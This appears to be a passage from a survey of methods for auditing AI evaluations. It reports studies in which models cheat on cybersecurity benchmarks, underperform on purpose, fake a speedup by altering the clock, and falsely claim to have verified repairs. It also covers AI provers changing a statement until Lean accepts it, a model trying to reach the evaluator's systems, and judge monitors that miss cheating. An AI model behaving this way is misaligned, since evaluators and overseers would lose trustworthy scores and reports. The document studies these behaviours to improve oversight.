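In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 runs, and 78 of those passes (37.1 percent) showed signs of cheating.

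This figure is a share of passes, whereas CAISI's 0.3 percent is a share of all transcripts. As a share of all transcripts, the newer figure is 78 of 506, or 15 percent, which is about 50 times CAISI's. Kouremetis and colleagues tested mostly newer models, gave them dedicated tools for searching the web, and also counted attempts to find the flag in the test software. They suggest that earlier evaluations may have suppressed cheating by forbidding it, but this can't explain the difference from CAISI, whose Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up answers.

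The two reviews also counted cheating differently. CAISI counted runs in which cheating led directly to the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass with signs of cheating, which would include one where the agent searched for a walkthrough, found nothing and then solved the task honestly. Their results suggest that this difference matters. Without an instruction not to cheat, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, 11 of them with signs of cheating, so they describe its score as inflated 2.4 times. With the instruction, it passed 20 tasks with no signs of cheating, so cheating had apparently added little or nothing to its score.

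A judge model and a pattern-matching program examined all the transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues added the program because the judge missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. People resolved the remaining disagreements, validated flagged actions and spot-checked medium-confidence verdicts. If neither the judge nor the program found anything, the pipeline accepted the transcript as clean, so the count excludes any cheating that both missed.

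### AISI's study of attempted cheating

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI counted successful and failed attempts to cheat in its own cybersecurity tests. The tasks require hacking, but the rules limit what the agent may attack and how. A judge model read the agent's reasoning and actions, then labelled individual actions and the whole run.

All five models tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. With 475 runs, random variation could shift a rate of this size by about three percentage points in either direction, so the order of the three GPT models may be due to chance.

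AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms. It also tested the judge on examples of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it misses. AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the judge may still miss some attempts.

This is a weaker kind of lower bound than CAISI's, because AISI does not report that people confirmed each flagged run. If agents cheated in 8 percent of runs, and the judge caught 90 percent of those but also flagged 5 percent of the honest ones, it would flag 11.8 percent of all runs, well above the true rate. The test for misses used only cheating that people had found, so it can't cover cheating that both people and the judge overlook.

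Reviewers can't rely on models' explanations or written reasoning to reveal cheating. When AISI asked models about their actions, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning in 87 percent of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent. A reviewer therefore has to examine what the agent did. Evidence from outside the transcript can also help. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems.

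### Reviewing passes and fails

AISI has a stricter policy for the capability results it publishes. Its staff manually review transcripts to make sure cheating has not inflated the scores. To AISI's knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results.

This claim is easier to support than a rate of attempted cheating. Only a pass can inflate a score, so reviewers who read every pass can skip the failed runs. The main remaining risk is that they don't recognise the cheating. AISI expects its methods may become less effective as models improve.

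Evidence that a score is too low is in the failed runs, as with B4's refusals, so reviewers who read only passing runs will miss it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. The audit can estimate how many of these failures were the benchmark's fault, but not how many passes were undeserved, because it included no passes.

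Reviewers can sometimes avoid sampling transcripts by checking the benchmark's tasks instead. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench Airline, a customer service benchmark, such as reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. When they excluded the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved five times out of five rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. A faulty task affects every transcript it produces, and people can check 50 tasks far more easily than thousands of transcripts.

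Reviewers who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks, so the 95 percent interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

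### What the MALT labels can measure

Evaluators who rely on judge models need transcripts with trustworthy labels to test those models on. In October 2025, METR released a collection for this purpose called MALT, which contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of these and found behaviour that could undermine a test, such as cheating or deliberate underperformance, in 1,676. The other 1,014 were benign.

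METR produced 1,505 of the 1,676 examples by instructing models to misbehave, then had another model remove mentions of the instructions from their reasoning. These are a kind of planted fault, and METR warns that many are more obvious than real misbehaviour might be. The other 171 arose naturally, and people reviewed every one. METR found them by investigating unusual scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and using some automated classification.

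Evaluators can use the labels to measure how well a judge model separates bad runs from benign ones. METR estimated that its staff could handle a judge that wrongly flags 5 percent of benign runs during an evaluation. At that false positive rate, the best judges caught 87 percent of cheating runs and 78 percent of runs with deliberate underperformance. If 100 of 10,000 runs involved cheating, such a judge would flag 87 of them along with 495 benign runs, and people would have to review all 582 to tell them apart.

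The detection rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because cheating runs with normal scores and no telltale words were less likely to enter the collection. METR also found that judges sometimes missed obvious cases. In one, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster altered the clock so that the program appeared to run 1,000 times faster. The judge, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10.

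METR chose many of the transcripts because they looked suspicious, so the labels can't show how common misbehaviour is. METR cautions against using them to estimate this.

METR presumes that the remaining 8,229 transcripts are benign, but nobody has thoroughly checked them. Based on the transcripts people did review, it expects about 6 percent of these labels to be wrong. That would be about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the number of confirmed natural examples. If the estimate is right, most of the natural problem behaviour in MALT is in the transcripts people haven't reviewed, although some of it may be minor. The estimate is uncertain because the choice of which runs to review is one of the sampling biases METR lists for the collection.

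### Sampling the unflagged transcripts

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for benchmark flaws such as broken tools or answers left where an agent could read them. They sampled transcripts that their checks had not flagged, much as lawyers do in an elusion test.

| Review | What people read | Random sample of unflagged transcripts? |
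|---|---|---|
| AISI, 6,390 transcripts | Selected failed runs, plus spot checks | No |
| CAISI | Every reported case of successful cheating | No |
| AISI, July 2026 | Known examples of cheating, used to test the judge | No |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Flagged actions, disagreements and medium-confidence verdicts | No |
| METR, MALT | 2,690 transcripts, including 1,014 benign ones | Some unflagged, but not a random sample |
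| Mohl and colleagues | 742 flagged and unflagged transcripts | Yes, within each benchmark |

For each benchmark, Mohl and colleagues aimed to draw 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts at random. They used inverse-probability weights to correct for reading a larger share of the flagged ones.

This allowed them to estimate how much each check missed. GPT-5.4 caught about 93 percent of the transcripts in which a task was vulnerable to guessing, but only 25 percent of those with an ambiguous answer format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17 percent of tool failures, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 46 percent. A confirmed rate of 0.3 percent would imply a true rate of about 0.32 percent if the check catches 93 percent of cases, and about 1.8 percent if it catches 17 percent. These figures don't apply to CAISI's judges, which had different instructions and a different target. Without a similar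 estimate for those judges, a reader can't tell how far the true rate is above the lower bound.

Estimating how many flaws a check misses requires reading many transcripts. Mohl and colleagues calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed flaws for a useful estimate. If one transcript in ten has a flaw, that means reading about 1,000 random transcripts. They reduced the work by reading more of the transcripts that the checks had flagged, but they still confirmed fewer than 100 flaws, so many of their uncertainty intervals are wide. Their graders could also see the checks' verdicts, which may have influenced the grading. Ruling out a high rate of flaws takes much less reading. If readers catch 80 percent of flaws, finding none in about 75 transcripts is enough to show that a flaw affects fewer than 5 percent of transcripts.

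A random sample would have given CAISI's Cybench review the upper limit it lacked on the rate of cheating. The four known cases were 0.3 percent of the transcripts, which implies a total of about 1,300. If people had read 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and found no cheating, CAISI could have reported with 95 percent confidence that the rate was between 0.3 and about 1.2 percent, assuming the readers missed nothing. To rule out four or more missed cases with the same confidence, they would have had to read about 700 transcripts, more than half the set, and find no cheating.

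Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some failures become visible only when an auditor analyses several transcripts together, so even reading every transcript separately would miss them. For example, a person could divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. To detect this, the auditor would have to sample users or projects and read all the transcripts belonging to each.

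## What happens when undecided claims are examined again

If *r* is the share of cases found to be violations and *u* is the share left undecided, the true violation rate is between *r* and *r* + *u*. Auditors can narrow that range by re-examining the undecided cases, and can also learn whether those cases had a higher violation rate than the rest.

### A second look at 198 research claims

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited four AI research systems. These systems read the literature, propose an idea, write code, run experiments and report the results, and they can test something other than what they report. In one project, the task was to improve a traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions, but the first version replaced the model instead. It would have been wrong to credit the result to an added correction,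 however good the score was.

A language model extracted the main claims from each system's files on three projects. A judge model then checked up to three things about each claim: whether the cited sources support the idea, whether the code that ran matches the method described, and whether the experiments support the conclusion. Each check of one claim is a record, and there were 706 in total. With a fixed budget for finding evidence, the judge found support for 491 records, found a mismatch in 17, and left the other 198 (28 percent) as unverifiable.

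Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra reassess all 198 with web access and a wider search for evidence. One of the four systems, XCIENTIST, is their own.

| System | All records | Mismatched at first | Unverifiable at first | Then supported | Then mismatched | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| Other three | 344 | 14 | 172 | 113 | 34 | 25 |
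| Total | 706 | 17 | 198 | 135 | 35 | 28 |

About two thirds of the unverifiable records turned out to be supported, so for most of them the evidence existed and the first search had missed it. But the undecided records were still worse than the others. For the three outside systems, 34 of the 147 records that the second look settled were mismatched, or 23 percent, compared with 14 of the 172 that the first audit had settled, or 8 percent. (XCIENTIST had too few mismatches for a useful comparison.)

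The first audit put the mismatch rate of those three systems between 4.1 and 54.1 percent, and the second look narrowed this to between 14.0 and 21.2 percent. Dropping the undecided records would have given 8.1 percent, well below the narrower range. All these figures assume the verdicts were right. The second look also skipped records that had passed the first audit, and a stronger model might have found mismatches there too, so part of the gap between 8 and 23 percent may come from the change of reviewer.

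The comparison between systems needs more caution, because Wang and colleagues designed both XCIENTIST and the audit. XCIENTIST stores the records the audit looks for, namely source passages, code versions and test results, and its developers presumably knew where to find them. Their main measure counts unverifiable records together with mismatched ones, so both accuracy and good record-keeping lower a system's score. XCIENTIST scored 8 percent and the other three together 54 percent. After the second look, at most 1.9 percent of XCIENTIST's records could be mismatched, compared with at least 14 percent for the others. XCIENTIST still looks better, but the audit judged each system on its own claims, which differed in content, and no independent group has repeated it.

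### Twenty records read by people

People then reviewed 20 records and kept the automated label for 14 of them, or 70 percent. Wang and colleagues call the 20 "selected" but give no rule for the selection. The reviewers kept all five "supported" labels, four of the five "mismatched" labels and five of the ten "unverifiable" labels.

The 30 percent error rate among these 20 records cannot be generalized to all the automated labels, because the 20 had a different mix of labels. Half were unverifiable and a quarter were mismatched, compared with 28 and 2 percent in the first audit. If the 20 had been drawn at random within each label, weighting them to match the first audit would give an agreement rate of about 85 percent. Even that figure would be very uncertain, because most of the 706 records were labelled "supported" and the 20 included only five of those. Finding no errors in five records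 is consistent with an error rate as high as 45 percent for that label.

Five of the six changes occurred because the reviewers could also look for evidence that the judge model never had. In one, the automated audit couldn't confirm that the code on file had produced two reported results. A reviewer found the records of both runs and matched the code to them. "Unverifiable" had been a reasonable label given the evidence available at the time. The sixth change was a disagreement about what a sentence meant. The sentence cited several studies together as motivation, and the reviewer did not read it as crediting every study with every feature.

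One of the five records that stayed unverifiable was a claim that earlier researchers had never tested a particular idea. Their abstracts mentioned no such test, but the researchers may still have run one.

The confirmed mismatches ranged from trivial to serious. One report gave a range of improvements as 1.06 to 1.75 percent when the correct figures were 1.05 to 1.76. Another swapped the results with and without a training technique, so it claimed that the technique hurt performance on two tasks where it had helped. Each error counts as one mismatch, so the mismatch rate alone doesn't show how much a reader would be misled.

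### 5,620 unsettled claims of verification

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), a study of coding agents, provides a much larger set of claims. The researchers gave agents software to repair and, in most runs, introduced an obstacle, such as making the source files read-only. When an agent finished, it filled in a form on which it reported, among other things, whether it had verified the repair.

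The audit of these answers covered 16,107 runs, in which agents claimed 5,674 times that they had verified their work. Chen and colleagues counted a claim as supported only if the transcript showed a successful, relevant test of the final code in the real project. They found 37 claims supported and 17 contradicted. The other 5,620, or 99 percent, remained unresolved.

The share of false claims could therefore be anywhere from 0.30 to 99.35 percent. Chen and colleagues point out that this range comes from missing labels and is not a confidence interval. Of the 54 settled claims, 31 percent were false, so agents sometimes claim verification falsely and sometimes truthfully. But the rate may be different among the rest, because only claims with clear enough evidence were settled, and true and false claims may not be equally easy to settle.

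These unresolved claims include some that nobody has examined, so more work might settle many of them. By contrast, two rounds of review had failed to settle the 28 claims left over in the research audit. If people could settle 300 claims drawn at random, they could estimate the share of false ones to within about six percentage points. Rerunning the tests on the repaired code wouldn't be enough, because a repair can be correct even if the agent never tested it.

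The agents' own reports may not help much. In the same study, agents could file tickets to ask a person for help. A judge model rated 3,149 of these tickets. Nearly all described the obstacle fully, but 36 percent gave an incomplete account of what the agent had done and verified.

Some claims would be hard to settle even with a complete record. In nine runs, GPT-5.6 Terra claimed to have verified a repair although a package the project needed was missing. It had tested the code in isolation or with a substitute for the package, and it disclosed the missing package in eight of the nine reports. Whether such a test counts as verification depends on what "verified" means, which more evidence about the run cannot settle.

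### The gap between a claim and its formal translation

Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they use a proof assistant such as Lean, in which a small program checks every step of a proof. Somebody first has to translate the claim from ordinary language into Lean's formal language, and AI systems now do much of this work. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, but it may not match the claim the author made.

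In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but the Lean check did not verify the original proof.

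Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. For one estimate, the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and so proves slightly less. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they point out that the Lean check doesn't cover every step of the written version. They attribute such differences to how AI systems produce these translations. The system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof, including one that repairs or replaces the author's argument without flagging the change.

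A better translator can reduce these errors, but no algorithm can correctly resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. Bastounis and colleagues prove that this task is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

The meaning of a definition can depend on the answer to a hard computation. Suppose a text defines *k* as the smallest number of steps after which a certain program has stopped. If the program never stops, *k* does not exist. But Lean's standard library defines the minimum of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so the formal version could treat *k* as 0 without warning. The translator cannot tell whether the translation is faithful without knowing whether the program stops.

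This limit applies to methods that must work for every text. People and programs can still settle many individual cases, as the polynomial example shows. People have no general solution to the halting problem either, but they have an advantage when it is unclear what the author meant, because the author can explain.

### Splitting an ambiguous claim in two

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, November 2026) propose a procedure for deciding when to ask a person. They distinguish the author's claim from the *artefact*, the formal statement or program that a tool checks. After the tools have run, an auditor, which may be an AI system, compares each artefact with its claim and proposes one of five verdicts.

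| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The auditor found no mismatch between artefact and claim |
| Proof changed | The artefact proves the claim, but not in the way the author did |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt at a proof failed |
| Undecided | The auditor cannot establish whether the artefact matches the claim |
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else |

If more than one verdict applies, the claim gets the one lowest in the table. A changed statement ranks worst because readers would mistake it for an answer to the original question. One way to detect a mismatch is to change one assumption in the artefact and rerun the check. If the check still passes when the assumption should matter, the artefact did not depend on it.

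In the framework, a person makes decisions at four points. Before the run, the person states the claims, what would count as success, and any interpretation that the software must not choose. After the tools finish, the person reviews how the software interpreted each claim. After the audit, the person decides what to do about each mismatch. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms the record of which decisions were made by people and which by the AI.

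Between these points, the software runs without asking questions, so it needs a rule for ambiguous claims. If the ambiguity can't affect the answer, the software applies a published default. If one reading could be true and the other false, it checks both as separate claims. It makes these choices before any tool runs, so it can't pick whichever reading is easier to confirm.

Eigner and colleagues tried the tools on two short claims, using Lean and two mathematical programs, Wolfram Language and MATLAB. The first claim was that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*. This holds whether or not 0 counts as a natural number, because 6 divides 0. All three tools proved the claim, but MATLAB checked only the six possible remainders when *n* is divided by 6. The argument that these cover every number was in a comment, which MATLAB did not check. The software recorded this when it translated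 the code back into words.

The second claim was that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679. The claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded to two decimals, so the software split it into two claims. Wolfram Language and Lean refuted the exact version and proved the rounded one. MATLAB found the right value but could not prove that it was the maximum, so its results for both versions remained inconclusive.

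The author has to choose between the readings. If the exact value was intended, the paper should print 1/*e* instead. Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit on this example, so neither claim received one of the five verdicts. They also haven't measured how often the framework finds mismatches or how much human time it takes. The same AI model wrote the code for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim in the same way three times, in which case the matching results would be about a different claim.

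Splitting would also work for the email audit's unclear rule about documents that the agent corrects after approval. The auditor could report a violation rate for each reading of the rule and let whoever is responsible for the rule choose which reading applies.

### Sending hard cases to experts

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a larger project that combines automated checks with expert review. They are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a US government reference work, into Lean. Each translated statement goes through three checks:

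- Judge models compare it with the original. One judge does this directly, while another sees only a plain-English version that a separate model has written from the Lean code.
- A program calculates both sides of an equation at sample points, where possible, and compares the results.
- Once there is a proof, another program replaces the conclusion with a meaningless one. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict one another, in which case they would prove anything.

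Mei and Douglas added the last check after a judge model approved a statement about the zeros of certain functions. When they reviewed the proof, they found that its assumptions could not all be true.

If a statement fails the checks, an AI agent corrects simple mistakes, such as a wrong sign, and runs the checks again. Harder cases go into a file for human review. Auditor agents first review this file, fix whatever is simple and suggest solutions for the rest, so that experts can concentrate on questions such as a hidden assumption in the source. Any statement that an auditor agent edits must pass the checks again. Only experts can approve a statement that fails the checks, which they do rarely, for example when the printed source contains a mistake. With this process, Mei and Douglas completed about 1,000 entries, a tenth of the library, in two person-months.

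The combined checks let fewer errors through than a single judge model but create more work for people. On a test set from the project with 289 incorrect and 182 correct statements, they accepted 5 of the incorrect ones, while GPT-5.5 alone accepted 28. They also flagged 82 of the correct statements, compared with 32 for GPT-5.5, and experts would have to clear those 82 by hand.

The expert review also found errors in the human labels of other collections. Mei and Douglas report 61 defects among the statements labelled correct in one set of graduate-level problems, and 205 in RLM25, a set of 617 statements from research projects. RLM25 has no correctness labels, so they had assumed that all its statements were right. Such errors can make a good check look worse than it is, because it is marked down for rejecting faulty statements that are labelled correct.

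### Defects in Lean benchmarks

Developers use benchmarks made up of Lean statements to test how well AI systems prove theorems, so a faulty statement affects the reported scores. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 versions of five such benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total, many of which appear in more than one version.

The first checks used static checkers, which examine a statement without trying to prove it. Some of these look for places where Lean's arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic. For example, 2/0 equals 0 in Lean, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. If a statement contains a division, the checker tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero and reports a finding if it fails. Many findings are therefore undecided, since the divisor may be nonzero for a reason the checker missed.

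The checkers reported 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. Half of the 398 were unproved assumptions in one benchmark, ProverBench. The rest included statements with a counterexample and statements whose assumptions contradicted each other. Neither total gives the share of faulty problems, because one problem can produce several findings and the versions overlap.

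Ammanamanchi and colleagues then used language models in two ways. The first was to filter false alarms out of the static checkers' warnings. On 55 hand-labelled warnings, the best model was right 83 percent of the time. In ProverBench, this filtering removed 35 percent of the findings without losing any confirmed defect.

Second, models compared each formal statement with the original problem to find errors that static checkers can't detect, such as a missing condition. The 92 test problems were chosen because people had already identified errors in these collections, so they can't be used to estimate how common errors are. GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the labelled errors, but only 24 percent of its reports were correct, so a person would have to reject about three false alarms for every real error. The models were much better at noticing missing conditions than translations that changed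 the meaning.

A faithful Lean translation can be false if the original problem is wrong. For example, one ProverBench problem gives a formula for all the integer solutions of an equation but swaps two of the variables.

Such defects can make AI systems look worse than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects and tested two AI provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original 20, which were impossible to prove, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two.

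Defects can also make a system look better, because a statement that leaves out part of the problem is easier to prove. This happened when an AI system called Aristotle solved the Lean version of an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, and people discovered the mistake only because the proof was so easy.

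## How audits report what they could not verify

### Zero violations in zero tests

The release gate that Jeon describes was working as written when it passed a release without running either of its tests for false alarms. One rule counted the failures among tests that had produced a result and passed the release if the count was zero. With no results, the count was zero. Another rule blocked a release only if its combined answer was "false". When it had nothing to combine, it produced a marker for "no answer" instead, so it would also pass an empty run.

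Earlier steps had already hidden the problem. The setup step could not find the database, but it logged a warning and continued. Each affected test then accurately recorded an empty result. The only outward sign was that the gate finished in 48 seconds, and people can easily mistake a fast run for a good one.

The repaired gate uses the test definitions to work out how many tests should have run, because a fixed number would be wrong as soon as somebody added a test. Jeon also recommends trying every such rule on an input for which nothing runs. Ordinary inputs always produce some results, so they never expose the flaw. Six of the eleven tests written for the repaired rule failed on the old code, which had treated an empty set of results as a pass.

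A reported count of zero violations can mean that the check ran and found none, that no input could have triggered it, or that it never ran. Jeon argues that a zero is not evidence until someone establishes which of these it means.

Even a full count doesn't show that the tests would detect a fault. One detector in the same system was still working by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped working, the repaired gate would still have passed the release, because it checks only whether a test ran. An audit report needs separate evidence that the test detects what it should, such as the share of planted violations it caught.

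Knowing about the flaw did not prevent it from recurring. Jeon had written a program to search files for identifying details before publication, and it reported success even though it had skipped the only file it was given. Jeon had read the code several times without noticing the problem, and found it only by running the program.

### A status for each requirement

Sion and April, who planted the 46 faults described earlier, propose a report format that includes what nobody verified. Before anyone builds the software, a person approves a *verification contract* that lists, for each requirement, the claims to demonstrate, the evidence needed and any questions the specification leaves open. The final report gives each requirement one of four statuses: verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. It also describes the methods used, the strength of the evidence and the conditions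 the tests did not cover.

Their example is a service for documents and payments:

| Requirement | Status | Support | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can read only their own documents | Verified | All four claims held, and the tests caught every deliberately altered version of the program | None listed |
| Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction | Violated | A payment timed out, the user retried, and the service recorded two transactions | Simultaneous retries on several servers |

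The recommendation is to block the release, and a person makes the final decision. Sion and April leave out an overall trust score because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number. A score would also let thorough tests of a minor requirement offset missing tests of a serious one.

The example is only an illustration, since their experiment did not produce contracts or reports in this format. They call for a user study to test whether such reports help people make better release decisions. Their experiment supports showing the evidence behind a verdict. Their defective test software counted tests it could not run as failures, the opposite mistake from Jeon's gate, and a person who saw only "block" could not have known that those tests had not run.

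### Comparisons that the evidence cannot settle

Some audits compare two systems, or one system with and without a safeguard. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes a program that checks such comparisons and returns "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive" for each claim. Zhu and Chang tried it on 1,392 records of simulated sales that an earlier study had used to test a guardrail on the sellers. Many of the buyers and sellers were AI agents.

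They begin by defining when the surviving records are enough to settle a claim. Let τ be a complete course of events, *φ*(τ) the records it leaves behind, and *c*(τ) the correct answer to the claim. The records are sufficient if, for any two courses of events,

*φ*(τ₁) = *φ*(τ₂) implies *c*(τ₁) = *c*(τ₂).

The records of the email whose approval log was lost, described earlier, don't meet this condition, and ordinary transcripts can fail it too. Zhu and Chang considered 12 claims about the sales and found that a transcript with the final outcome was not enough to settle any of them. For example, calculating how much a buyer gained requires knowing how much the buyer privately valued the product.

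People had already judged five of the comparisons by hand, and the program gave the same verdict on all five.

| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the groups differ only in the guardrail? | Invalid | They also used different formats for offers |
| Did they differ only in the guardrail when the experiment was rerun? | Pass | Both groups used the same format |
| Did sellers respond as expected to stronger profit incentives? | Inconclusive | Profit rose by 8.0, but the lower confidence limit was −2.7 |
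| Was the guardrail's effect stable over repeated runs? | Inconclusive | The estimate was 37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3 |
| Could the program recompute the accounts for scripted sellers? | Pass | Every record matched |

There are only five labels, and a rule that always gave the same answer to each kind of question could have matched four of them. Zhu and Chang accept that the agreement shows only that the program follows the manual audit faithfully, not that it is accurate. They also tested the program on two invented data sets, one with a clear response to incentives and one with a stable effect. It passed both tests, so it doesn't always answer "inconclusive" to questions about incentives or stability.

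The program judged four questions for each of six past experiments and returned "inconclusive" for 12 of the 24 judgments. In 10 of these, nobody had defined the necessary test when planning the experiment. In the other two, the test existed but the results were too uncertain. A report should separate these cases, because more data would help only with the last two.

Zhu and Chang then ran a new experiment to test whether the program would detect missing records. They registered 30 sales before any took place. When they withheld the final record of one sale, the program could no longer confirm that the set was complete or that the accounts added up, but it still confirmed that both groups had followed the same procedure. When they withheld the buyers' private information instead, it confirmed that no sale was missing and returned "inconclusive" for every claim about money. Keeping these records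 added 0.021 percent to the time the models took.

The program can't detect a run that nobody registered. In this experiment, one operator held all the keys used to sign and encrypt the records, so the safeguards against tampering depended on that operator. The written rules may be unclear to outsiders. In an informal test, another language model read them and correctly predicted only 3 of 11 verdicts.

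An audit can miss incidents if it starts from an incomplete list of records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after searching for break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR.

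Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is a useful check, but the search could still miss about half of such incidents. Reading a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts the first stage set aside would help bound how many incidents it missed.

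### What auditing rules require

Accountants have had to report on incomplete evidence for much longer. Under the PCAOB's AS 3105, an auditor who could not examine something important can issue a *qualified opinion*, which describes the accounts as fair except for the possible effects of the unexamined matter, or a *disclaimer*, which gives no opinion. The choice depends on how much the missing work could matter to the accounts as a whole. Under a similar test in the international standard, ISA 705, the auditor qualifies the opinion if the possible errors are material but confined to one part of the accounts, and disclaims an opinion if they are both material and pervasive.

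Two other rules in AS 3105 are relevant to AI audits. An auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client significantly restricted the audit. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts may not add favourable opinions on individual items, because readers might take these as reassurance about the whole. Sion and April's proposed report format, by contrast, allows a favourable status for one requirement when another is unverified. That is more informative for engineers, but a company could quote only the favourable lines.

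These standards cover financial statements and do not require anyone to audit an AI system. An AI system is relevant to a financial audit only if it affects the accounts, for example by estimating the value of a bank's loans.

The European Union's Digital Services Act does apply to some AI systems. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of each online platform or search engine that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audit covers duties that concern recommendation systems, advertising and content moderation. A company that sells an email agent to businesses has no duty under Article 37 unless it also runs a designated service.

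The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with no category for an undecided result. If the auditor could not audit certain elements or reach an opinion, the report must explain the circumstances and the reasons. Under the Commission's delegated regulation on these audits, the auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each obligation, with a reasonable level of assurance, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

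Most rules for AI audits are less detailed. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) found that most proposed policies gave little guidance on how to carry out an audit, and that the EU AI Act had no rules on auditors' independence. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion, does have rules on who may act as an auditor.

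Lam and colleagues propose an audit modelled on financial audits, in which the auditor checks a published list of conditions that must all hold. A single condition that the auditor could not examine therefore prevents certification. They want each condition to be precise enough to have an unambiguous answer, and at least some of the results to be public. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) also drew on business accounting to design a report template. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Companies are not required to follow either proposal.

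### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers of the most capable models publish their own risk assessments and sometimes invite outsiders to review them. In August 2026, Anthropic published one covering Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the ITmedia news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

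Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without being detected. Another is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this second claim. Taken separately, two lead Anthropic to rate such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". The combined rating is stronger than any one argument supports, which is reasonable only if the arguments would not all be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

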